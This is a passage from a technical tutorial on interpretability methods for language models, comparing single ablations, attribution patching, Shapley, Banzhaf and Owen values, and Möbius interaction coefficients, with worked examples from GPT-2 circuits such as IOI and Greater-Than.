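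The averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs is larger than its average.

### When the gap is small

The mediated interaction is the curvature term δ_Mᵀ H δ_B from the discussion of output measures, so its size has a limit:

|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature).

Here ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are how far M's output and its bypass move between the two texts, and the greatest curvature is taken over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if changing the text leaves M or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the output add.

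This explains why the two scores agree on some tasks and not on others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of attention heads using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match exactly. The first five rows are for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Difference between the texts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
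| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The profession changes to "man" or "woman" | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (completing "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year) | The start year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI in GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL | The start year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.10 |

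Choosing very similar texts makes the scores agree, but partly because the scores then miss components that behave similarly on both texts. When the two names in an IOI sentence are swapped, one name still occurs twice, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition change little. Noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted sentence has unrelated names.

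The same bound casts doubt on the common practice of validating attribution methods on transformers compiled with Tracr. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance which components carry out the computation. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can therefore interact only if some operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts.

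Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the mediated interaction was below 0.00001 for every component-input pair in 99 of 129 Tracr programs from a standard benchmark. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that ignores interactions can therefore recover the right components in compiled models but fail on trained ones, where the two scores may barely agree.

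### What a joint removal adds

So far the interaction has been between one component and everything else. Removing several components brings in interactions among them. Write r(T) for the removal effect of a set T. For two components,

r({A, B}) = r(A) + r(B) + I(A, B),

where I is their interaction. For three, there are three single effects, three pair terms and one triple term, which is whatever the singles and pairs leave unexplained:

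I(A, B, C) = r({A, B, C}) − r({A, B}) − r({A, C}) − r({B, C}) + r(A) + r(B) + r(C).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, for a set of any size, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one term for every group of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has 26 single effects, 325 pair terms and about 67 million terms in all, so researchers summarise them with interaction indices.

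Two early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small interact on the Greater-Than task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the others, and ablated each block by replacing its output with its average over prompts whose start year ends in 01. Ablating the layer 1 block lowered the measure by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both blocks together lowered it by 1.107. The difference of 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect, is the interaction, or pair term. It is positive, so the two blocks are partly redundant. The interaction was 0.194 when the blocks' outputs were instead replaced with those from each prompt's own corrupted version, so the result does not depend on averaging.

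Other pairs of early blocks have negative interactions. Layer 0 has interactions of −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361 with layers 1, 2 and 3, because ablating layer 0 already deprives those layers of input they need. A sum of separate scores can therefore err in both directions within the same small group, and the errors can cancel. In the three-component game they cancel exactly, because the interaction between P and B is +1 and the triple term is −1.

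The decomposition also applies to groups, and it explains why ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference on IOI less than ablating the 26 circuit heads alone (3.68 against 4.75). Ablating the other 118 heads while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.52. When the circuit has already been ablated, ablating those 118 heads raises the logit difference by 1.08. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the reversal is not due to a few odd sentences.

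Comparing noising with denoising can't identify which components interact. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive mediated interactions, but only joint ablation shows that they interact with the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, induction or duplicate-token head have negative interactions, as expected of steps in a chain, while all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive interactions.

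### Attribution patching

Even single ablations become expensive in large models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating them all at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean text x and the corrupted text x′, and store every component's outputs, a(x) and a(x′).
2. Run one backward pass on the clean text to get the gradient of the output measure L with respect to every component's output.
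3. Score each component by (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∇L, the change in its output multiplied by the gradient.

The same arithmetic works for connections between components, where it is called edge attribution patching. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Two forward passes and one backward pass replace a separate run for each connection.

The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly from its clean value to its corrupted one, and it can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of 0.27 between estimated and exact scores, with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons the estimate misses components. Attention may already be saturated, which leaves its gradient close to zero, or positive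 and negative effects may cancel.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to curvature in the layers after the component. If δ is the change in a component's output, the leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the curvature of the output measure with respect to that output. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On IOI, head 4.11 ranks seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

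An additional backward pass can estimate the leading error. Zhang and Wang divide this error by the original estimate to flag unreliable scores, then correct only those. Repeating the correction in five small steps cut the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18.1% to 3.0%. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.7% to 64.4%.

Integrated gradients deal with flat gradients in another way. If the output stays level near the clean activation and falls only closer to the corrupted one, the gradient at the clean end is zero even though the component matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore blend the two texts' input embeddings in several proportions, compute the gradient at each blend and use the average. They found five blends sufficient. The resulting method, EAP-IG, gave scores that correlated above 0.8 with exact patching on all six of their tasks, always higher than the single-gradient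 version. A slower variant keeps the input text fixed and blends one component's output at a time between its clean and corrupted values.

These methods treat interactions differently, as two formulas show. Let p and b be outputs that equal 1 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted text. Either output is enough to make y equal 1 if y = p + b − pb, but both are necessary if y = pb.

| Measurement | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
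|---|---|---|
| Exact removal of p | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching for p | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, moving p alone | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, moving p and b together | ½ | ½ |
| Exact removal of both | 1 | 1 |

Attribution patching and the one-component variant estimate the effect of a single removal, so even a perfect estimate cannot show how removing one component changes the effect of removing another. Moving two components' outputs together, as blending the texts does, splits their interaction equally between their scores. The scores then sum to the joint effect, but they do not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

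Blending has not solved the backup problem in practice either. When Gong and colleagues used EAP-IG to rank the heads of GPT-2 small, a known IOI backup outranked another head 58% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary attribution patching and 50% for guessing.

Estimating joint effects requires a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every pair of components, where Hᵢⱼ measures how changing one component's output alters the effect of changing the other's. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they aim to rank components one at a time.

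Later refinements share that aim. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from a rule for passing credit backwards through the network. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small sample of exact ablations to learn typical errors. This correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion. However, the paper cautions that accurate single effects do not guarantee a circuit that works when researchers intervene on all of it.

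Hanna and colleagues' results support this. On a task where the model must name a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with one choice of loss found a circuit that fully reproduced the model's performance, but circuits built from exact single-connection scores did not. Exact scores did better on IOI, where they quickly passed 80% while both gradient methods levelled off near 60% with the logit difference as the measure.

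### Evidence that single scores work

Good evidence also supports one-at-a-time scores. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used only ordinary forward passes to compute how strongly each component's output feeds into later attention heads and MLP blocks. They then subtracted that output from the input to either the later heads or the later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted general text.

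Across 156 such knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. In models with 160 million or more parameters, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. A score that only separated early layers from late ones could not produce these within-layer correlations.

The experiment shows that a score that takes little compute can rank the effects of single knockouts. But each knockout cut off only one component, so the experiment does not test what happens when several are removed together. In the three-component game, even perfect predictions of all three single ablations would not reveal the effect of removing P and B together. A rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the effects, which a sum depends on.

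The online version of Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describes most patching effects as linear and additive in logits, which is a broader reason for optimism about one-at-a-time scores. That description may well fit most sets of components, but the sets that interest auditors are unusual because their members were selected for doing related work.

### Comparing joint with summed effects

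The direct test is to ablate a set of components together and compare the loss with the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. Published examples show several ways to misread the result.

First, the result depends on the output measure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated the ten top-ranked heads for each of three kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the individual effects for one kind and 1.27 to 1.48 times for the others. But the study measured effects by KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions. For small logit shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so ten heads that each push the same logits by the same small amount would have a joint effect about ten times the sum, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. A ratio near 1 in KL divergence is therefore not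 evidence that the effects are additive.

Ratios also become unstable when the expected sum is near zero, as *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) warns. In its clearest case, the medical model AlphaMed-8B, removing a group of heads and a group of MLP neurons together had an effect 1.81 smaller than the expected sum of 7.63. The paper calls this redundancy, though it is synergy in the sense used here. It leaves the smaller gaps in its other models uninterpreted until they are replicated.

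A workable procedure for a new behaviour is as follows.

1. Use a logit difference, and the same replacement method for single and joint ablations.
2. Rank the components on one half of the prompts and run the remaining steps on the other half. Otherwise the top scores will include some lucky overestimates, and their sum will be too high.
3. Ablate the top k components together. Record the joint effect minus the sum, with its uncertainty across prompts.
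4. Do the same for perhaps 100 random sets of k components from the same layers. Random sets often have small effects and so little room to interact, so include some whose joint effect is close to that of the top set.
5. Ablate random halves of the top set, to catch interactions that cancel in the whole.

For GPT-2 small, this adds a few hundred runs per prompt to the 144 single ablations. The results permit different conclusions.

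| Top-ranked set | Random sets | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Joint effect close to the sum, in the halves too | Close to the sum | The separate scores predict the effect of removing these components on these prompts. Backups may still exist outside the set. |
| Joint effect above the sum | Close to the sum | The set contains redundancy and single scores understate it. Report the effect of the group, and do not dismiss members with low scores. |
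| Joint effect below the sum | Close to the sum | Members depend on one another, or the behaviour has little left to lose. Do not present the scores as shares of the behaviour. |
| Close to the sum | Far from the sum | The scores may serve for this set, but a low score elsewhere does not show that a component is unimportant. |
| Far from the sum | Equally far, in the same direction | The output measure or the ablation may be responsible. Change one of them and repeat before interpreting the components. |

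The warning about backups in the first row applies to IOI. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers together caused a loss of 0.28 logits, close to the 0.30 sum of their individual losses. Random sets of heads were also roughly additive. The eight backups showed little interaction when ablated without the name movers, with a joint loss of 0.30 against a sum of 0.37. Ablating all eleven heads together caused a loss of 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 sum of their individual losses.

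Testing random sets of heads would rarely have exposed this interaction. Three heads drawn at random from the other 141 have about a one in six chance of including at least one of the eight backups, and the interaction appears only if the name movers are ablated as well. An additive result therefore supports a claim only about the tested set. To claim that nothing outside the set can take over, a researcher has to ablate the set first and then search the remaining components. One way to do this is conditional co-ablation, which ranks those components by how much their removal effects grow.

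## Dividing credit with Shapley and Banzhaf values

In the three-component game, P, B and the idle component D all have a removal effect of 0. P and B differ from D only when other components are missing, so a score that separates them from D has to combine several ablations. The best-known such scores come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among the players who jointly produce it. Here the players are the components, and v(S) is the payoff when only the components in S are present.

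### Averaging over orders or over subsets

The marginal contribution of component i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the gain from restoring i when only the components in S are intact. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of this gain over all n! orders in which the n candidate components can be restored one at a time, starting with all of them ablated (six orders for three components). In each order, S is the set of components restored before i.

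| Order of restoration | Credit to U | Credit to P | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U, B, P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, U, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, U, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Many orders place the same set S before i, which gives an equivalent formula:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

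The Banzhaf value takes its name from the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it to measure voting power. It gives every subset of the other components the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Restoring U raises v from 0 to 1 for three of the four subsets of {P, B}, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Of the four subsets of {U, B}, only {U} gives the same increase when P is restored, so P has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, as does B. The three values sum to 5/4, although restoring all three components raises v by only 1.

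A third formula, due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, clarifies how the scores are related. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Suppose each of the other components is intact with probability q, independently, and let eᵢ(q) be i's expected marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the integral of eᵢ(q) from q = 0 to q = 1. The Banzhaf value is eᵢ(½), and the single removal effect is eᵢ(1), since all the others are then intact. In the game, e_U(q) = 2q − q² and e_P(q) = q(1 − q). The second function is zero at both ends, so measuring P's contribution only in the intact model, or only with everything else ablated, misses its importance.

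### Four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the loss from ablating every candidate |
| Symmetry | Two components get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither |
| Null player | A component that never changes v gets 0 |
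| Additivity | If one measure is the sum of two others, a component's score on it is the sum of its scores on the two |

The proof breaks v into simple games. For any set T, let u_T be 1 if every member of T is intact and 0 otherwise. Any value function that starts from v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way. For the three-component game,

v = u_{UP} + u_{UB} − u_{UPB}.

The weight on u_T is the Möbius coefficient of T, the part of v that belongs to exactly that group. For a term with weight c, components outside T get nothing by the null player axiom. Members of T get equal scores by symmetry, so each score must be c/|T| by efficiency. Additivity lets us add each component's scores across the terms. U gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = 2/3, and P gets ½ − ⅓ = 1/6. The four axioms fully determine these scores, so no other rule satisfies all of them.

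The Banzhaf value instead gives each member of T the amount c/2^(|T|−1). Each member of a pair gets half the coefficient, but each member of a triple gets only a quarter, which leaves a quarter unassigned. The Banzhaf value therefore violates efficiency, though it satisfies the other three axioms. It is useful when researchers are unsure how finely to divide a model, because if they merge two components and always ablate them together, the merged component's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two separate values. For example, P and B have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the merged component PB has a value of 1/2. The Shapley values of P and B sum to 1/3, but PB's Shapley value is 1/2.

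Whether an auditor should want these axioms depends on what the finding is about. Efficiency matters if it is about shares, such as "these heads account for 40% of the effect". In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that efficiency is the critical axiom for interpreting models because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They add that the choice of v matters more than the rule for dividing it. Efficiency does not help an auditor who wants to know whether disabling certain components would stop a behaviour. In the game, for example, the single removal effects also sum to the right total, but they miss both providers (P and B).

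The null player axiom gives a value of 0 to any component that never changes v. Auditors also need the converse, that a component with a value of 0 never changes v, and this can fail. Suppose v is 1 when exactly one of two components is intact and 0 otherwise. Each component then adds 1 if it is restored first and subtracts 1 if it is restored second, so both have a Shapley value of 0 even though restoring either one always changes v. If restoring a component never lowers v, a value of 0 does guarantee that the component is idle, but the negative name movers on the IOI task violate this condition.

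Symmetry is reasonable if v is the only information available. It also means that no score of this kind can show that P produces the behaviour in the intact model while B is inactive. To find out which one is active, an auditor has to measure something else, such as direct effects.

Additivity is useful in practice because it makes a component's score on an average over prompts equal to the average of its scores on the separate prompts. This holds for an average logit difference but not for a ratio of averages. Additivity also has the weakest justification of the four axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that game theorists have described it as mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others. Without it, a rule that splits the total equally among all components that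 are not null players would also qualify. That rule would give U, P and B 1/3 each, so additivity is needed to rule out giving U the same score as P.

### Why single removal effects are not Shapley values

A single removal effect is one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley average, the one for orders in which the component comes last. Since a component comes last in 1/n of all orders,

φᵢ = (1/n) × removal effect of i + the contribution from all other orders.

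Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use this equation to argue that removal effects, which they call leave-one-out values, can be Shapley values only in the degenerate case where a component contributes nothing unless all the others are present.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conclusion is right for most networks, but they misdescribe the exception. In the degenerate case, the equation gives a Shapley value of 1/n of the removal effect, so the two are proportional but not equal. They are equal when the component's average contribution in the orders where it is not added last matches its removal effect. This happens in every additive game, where a component contributes the same amount to every set. Their positive result is an example. They treat attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes, and blocking one unit in a layer reduces the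 total flow by the same amount whichever other units in that layer are blocked.

Comparing joint with summed effects is therefore a partial check on whether Shapley values are worth the additional runs. Single-removal effects equal the Shapley values if effects are additive over all subsets, but when effects interact, the two kinds of score measure different things and neither is an estimate of the other.

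### Dilution

Shapley values give redundant components some credit, but the credit shrinks quickly as their number grows. Suppose the behaviour needs U and any one of U's k interchangeable providers. When components are added in random order, U gets the credit unless it comes first, so its value is k/(k + 1). A provider gets the credit only if U comes first and that provider second, which happens in 1/(k(k + 1)) of the orders.

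| Providers (k) | U, Shapley | Each provider, Shapley | All providers together, Shapley | Each provider, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |

With ten providers, each gets less than 1% of the credit and all ten together get 9%, even though the behaviour needs at least one of them and disappears when all ten are removed. A cut-off of 2% would exclude every provider once there are seven. Compared with the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value gives each provider more credit when there are two but much less when there are ten, because a provider contributes only when all the other providers are absent, and with ten providers very few subsets meet that condition.

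Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a group is unimportant, even when every score is exact. Adding up the scores does not solve this problem, because the sum shrinks too.

The score also depends on which components count as candidates. If B is a candidate, P's Shapley value is 1/6. If the researcher excludes B and keeps it intact, P's value is 0, because B always compensates for P's ablation. If the researcher ablates B throughout, P's value is ½. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for input features. When they add an exact copy of a feature, the scores of the other features change, and the two copies' scores do not sum to the original's. They warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different numbers.

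### Grouped components and restricted orders

Owen also proposed a remedy for cases where the groups are known in advance. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep each group's members together. Such an order is made by shuffling the groups and then the members within each group. With the groups {U} and {P, B}, four of the six orders remain, and U gets ½ while P and B get ¼ each. A group's total is the Shapley value it would have as a single component. If all the providers are in one group, that group gets ½ however many there are, so each of ten providers gets 1/20 instead of 1/110.

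The wrong grouping can be worse than no grouping. If a researcher groups U with P and leaves B by itself, B always arrives before both or after both. It adds nothing in either position, so its Owen value is 0 and the backup again appears to contribute nothing. Grouping heads by layer or by position in the network could cause this error, so groups should be based on evidence about which components can replace one another.

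Frye and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom but keep the other three, which allows any weighting of the orders. To favour root causes among a model's input features, they use only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A feature that comes early then gets the credit for everything it helps to predict.

Applying the same idea to a layered network has the reverse effect. If U must return before P and B, nothing in the model can use its output when it returns, so U gets 0 and P and B get ½ each. If P and B must return first, U gets all the credit.

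| Rule | U | P | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Owen value, groups {U} and {P, B} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Owen value, groups {U, P} and {B} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Upstream components return first | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Downstream components return first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

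The layer order alone does not determine which direction to choose, and U gets either no credit or all of it depending on the choice. Frye and colleagues designed their method for causal relations in the data. They mention other work that treats the model's own computation as the causal process and finds ordinary Shapley values sufficient for that purpose.

### From lesion studies to language models

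Neuroscientists turned to these methods because of the same problem that ablation raises in transformers. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, an early example, gave each unit of a network a contribution value, choosing the values that best predicted performance after several units were damaged at once. These predictions were much better than ones based on single lesions. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan and colleagues (2004) used the Shapley value instead, calling their method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling.

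Biologists can rarely test every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) therefore trained a statistical model on the combinations they had and computed Shapley values from its predictions for the full set. For five yeast genes that help repair DNA, they had 21 of the 32 possible combinations, and the model explained 79.6% of the variation in held-out results. *RAD18* had one of the two highest Shapley values. It multiplies every other term in their simplified formula for the whole system, so it has the same role as U. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, they had only 31 of 256 combinations, so most of the data behind those Shapley values were predictions.

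*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a small network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing neurons one at a time made two input neurons look most important, and silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 sampled orderings of the neurons. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself also did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the whole neuron removed that connection too.

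Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is true if the Shapley value is the correct measure of contribution, but the experiment does not establish that it is. The single lesion correctly showed that the network plays about as well without neuron 0. It did not show that the neuron matters a great deal in damaged versions of the network, or that part of the neuron can do harm when the rest is gone.

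The method is still in clinical use. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas and adds one more player for the rest of the brain. Researchers who study a short list of heads could likewise treat all the remaining heads as one player to measure how much credit the list leaves out.

Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values are possible only when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of an attention head in a language model among its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. These three parts have eight subsets, so eight runs are enough for an exact calculation. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) had to estimate Shapley values for the units of an image model from samples, as does any study with many components.

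*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit et al., 2025) applies the approach to Mixtral-8x7B, a large language model with 256 experts. It also extends the approach to outputs with many dimensions, so that a unit in an image generator gets a separate score for every pixel.

### Objections to averaging

The first objection is that most of the average comes from states the model never enters. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of intact components, from none to all. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the state in which the other 143 are all intact therefore gets only 1/144 of the weight. The Banzhaf value is more extreme. Nearly all its weight falls on states in which between 54 and 89 of the other heads are intact, so it describes a head's role in a model that has lost about half its heads.

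Kumar and colleagues raise this objection against SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. They cite researchers who exploited the problem by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs SHAP uses, so the SHAP scores made the models look fair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and argues that some sets of features should not count at all in explaining a prediction.

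The usual defence of ablation, that the researcher plans to delete the head and so cares about the deleted state, is weaker here because nobody plans to delete a random half of the heads. A better reply is to change the weights. Owen's formula allows any value of q, and at q = 0.9 most components stay intact. U then scores 0.99, P and B score 0.09 each, and the idle component D scores 0. The scores no longer sum to the total, but they distinguish a backup from an idle component using states closer to the intact model.

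The second objection is that an average does not describe a component's causal role, because two components can produce a behaviour in three quite different ways and get the same scores each time.

| Mechanism | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Removal effect of each | Shapley and Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each supplies half | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
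| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

An auditor who saw only the last column could not tell whether disabling one component would stop the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton that has the same structure as the three-component game. A beetle grows long wings if it develops at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to mention the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The Shapley values, 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, hide this distinction. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

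A researcher can report the separate marginal contributions along with their average, since the computation already produces them. Another option is to measure a component's effect after one chosen ablation instead of averaging over all of them. Gong and colleagues draw this contrast between *Neuron Shapley* and conditional co-ablation. If P is ablated, removing B causes a drop of 1, which is more informative about B than an average of 1/6.

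*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can rank inputs wrongly. It constructs functions in which an irrelevant feature gets credit while a relevant one gets 0, where a relevant feature is one that belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. The corresponding sets of components in the game are {U, P} and {U, B}, and the scores agree with them, since U, P and B get credit and D gets none. This agreement holds whenever v is always 0 or 1 and restoring a component never lowers it, but real models can violate both conditions.

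### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general negative result about input features. A user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes slightly from its value in a given example. The theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the model's output on the example minus its average output over a baseline set of inputs.
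- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the small range, and some of the baseline lies in that interval but outside the small range. Second, for any behaviour the user wants to detect within the small range, the class of possible models includes every model that behaves that way there and continues outside it in at most two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption for simple behaviours.

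Under these conditions, no test based only on the scores can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. In the worst case over models, the true positive rate and true negative rate of any such test sum to at most 1, which is no better than guessing. The proof changes the model outside the small range to show that, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so such scores may still be useful for some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at finding which way to change a feature to raise the output, or at finding features to which the output is insensitive. Plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

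The theorem also does not apply directly to ablation. Its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values, but a component in v(S) is either intact or ablated. The theorem is also about small changes to a feature rather than its removal. The same problem still arises with ablation, because the table of three mechanisms shows that components with identical Shapley values can have removal effects of 0, ½ and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For an auditor, that means running the ablation that the finding is about.

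### Taking the minimum

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its minimum marginal contribution, rather than the average used by the Shapley value, to find features that no others can replace. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. The Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The minimum contribution is 0 for X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃.

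The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that if adding a feature to a set S changes nothing, adding it to any larger set containing S also changes nothing. Under this condition, Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's minimum contribution is 0 exactly when its contribution to the set of all other features is 0. They show that the condition follows from standard assumptions about input features. They also suggest that it is plausible for heads and circuits that work as separate modules, but warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or reorganisation after ablation may violate it.

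The three-component game violates it, because restoring U alone adds 0 but restoring U when P is intact adds 1. U's minimum is therefore 0, although removing U from the intact model destroys the behaviour. P and B also have a minimum of 0, so all three components look redundant. The same problem occurs in any chain where a component has an effect only if another uses its output, and the IOI circuit consists largely of such chains.

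Even where the condition holds, the minimum adds little for ablation. By the theorem, the minimum is zero exactly when the removal effect is zero. A researcher can measure the removal effect in one additional run, and it has the same weakness, since two exact substitutes both score 0. Statisticians gain more from the minimum because they usually have to refit a model without each feature, and the estimates are noisy. In one simulation with 20 features, the sets that MinShap selected in different runs overlapped by 98% on average, compared with 71% for a leave-one-out method.

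## Measuring interactions between components

Two components each get a Shapley value of ½ whether either alone is enough for a behaviour, each supplies half of it, or both are necessary. A score for the pair can separate these mechanisms. An interaction index is a rule that gives such a score to every pair, and usually to larger groups as well. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several indices, which can give the same interaction different sizes and even different signs.

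### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficients that appeared in the derivation of the Shapley value can be computed directly from v. For a group S,

a(S) = sum over all T inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

For a pair, the coefficient is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the joint effect of the two components minus the sum of their individual effects. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of S gives v(S) exactly. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, therefore treat the coefficients as an equivalent way of writing v. Economists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends.

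In the three-component game, the coefficients are +1 for UP, +1 for UB, −1 for UPB and 0 for every other group. The −1 corrects for counting the same service twice when all three components are intact.

The same decomposition distinguishes the three mechanisms for two components, X and Y.

| Mechanism | a(X) | a(Y) | a(XY) | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
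| Each supplies half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The difficulty is the number of coefficients. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and far more groups of four or more. Researchers therefore want scores for single components and pairs that also account for larger groups, and the indices differ in how they do this.

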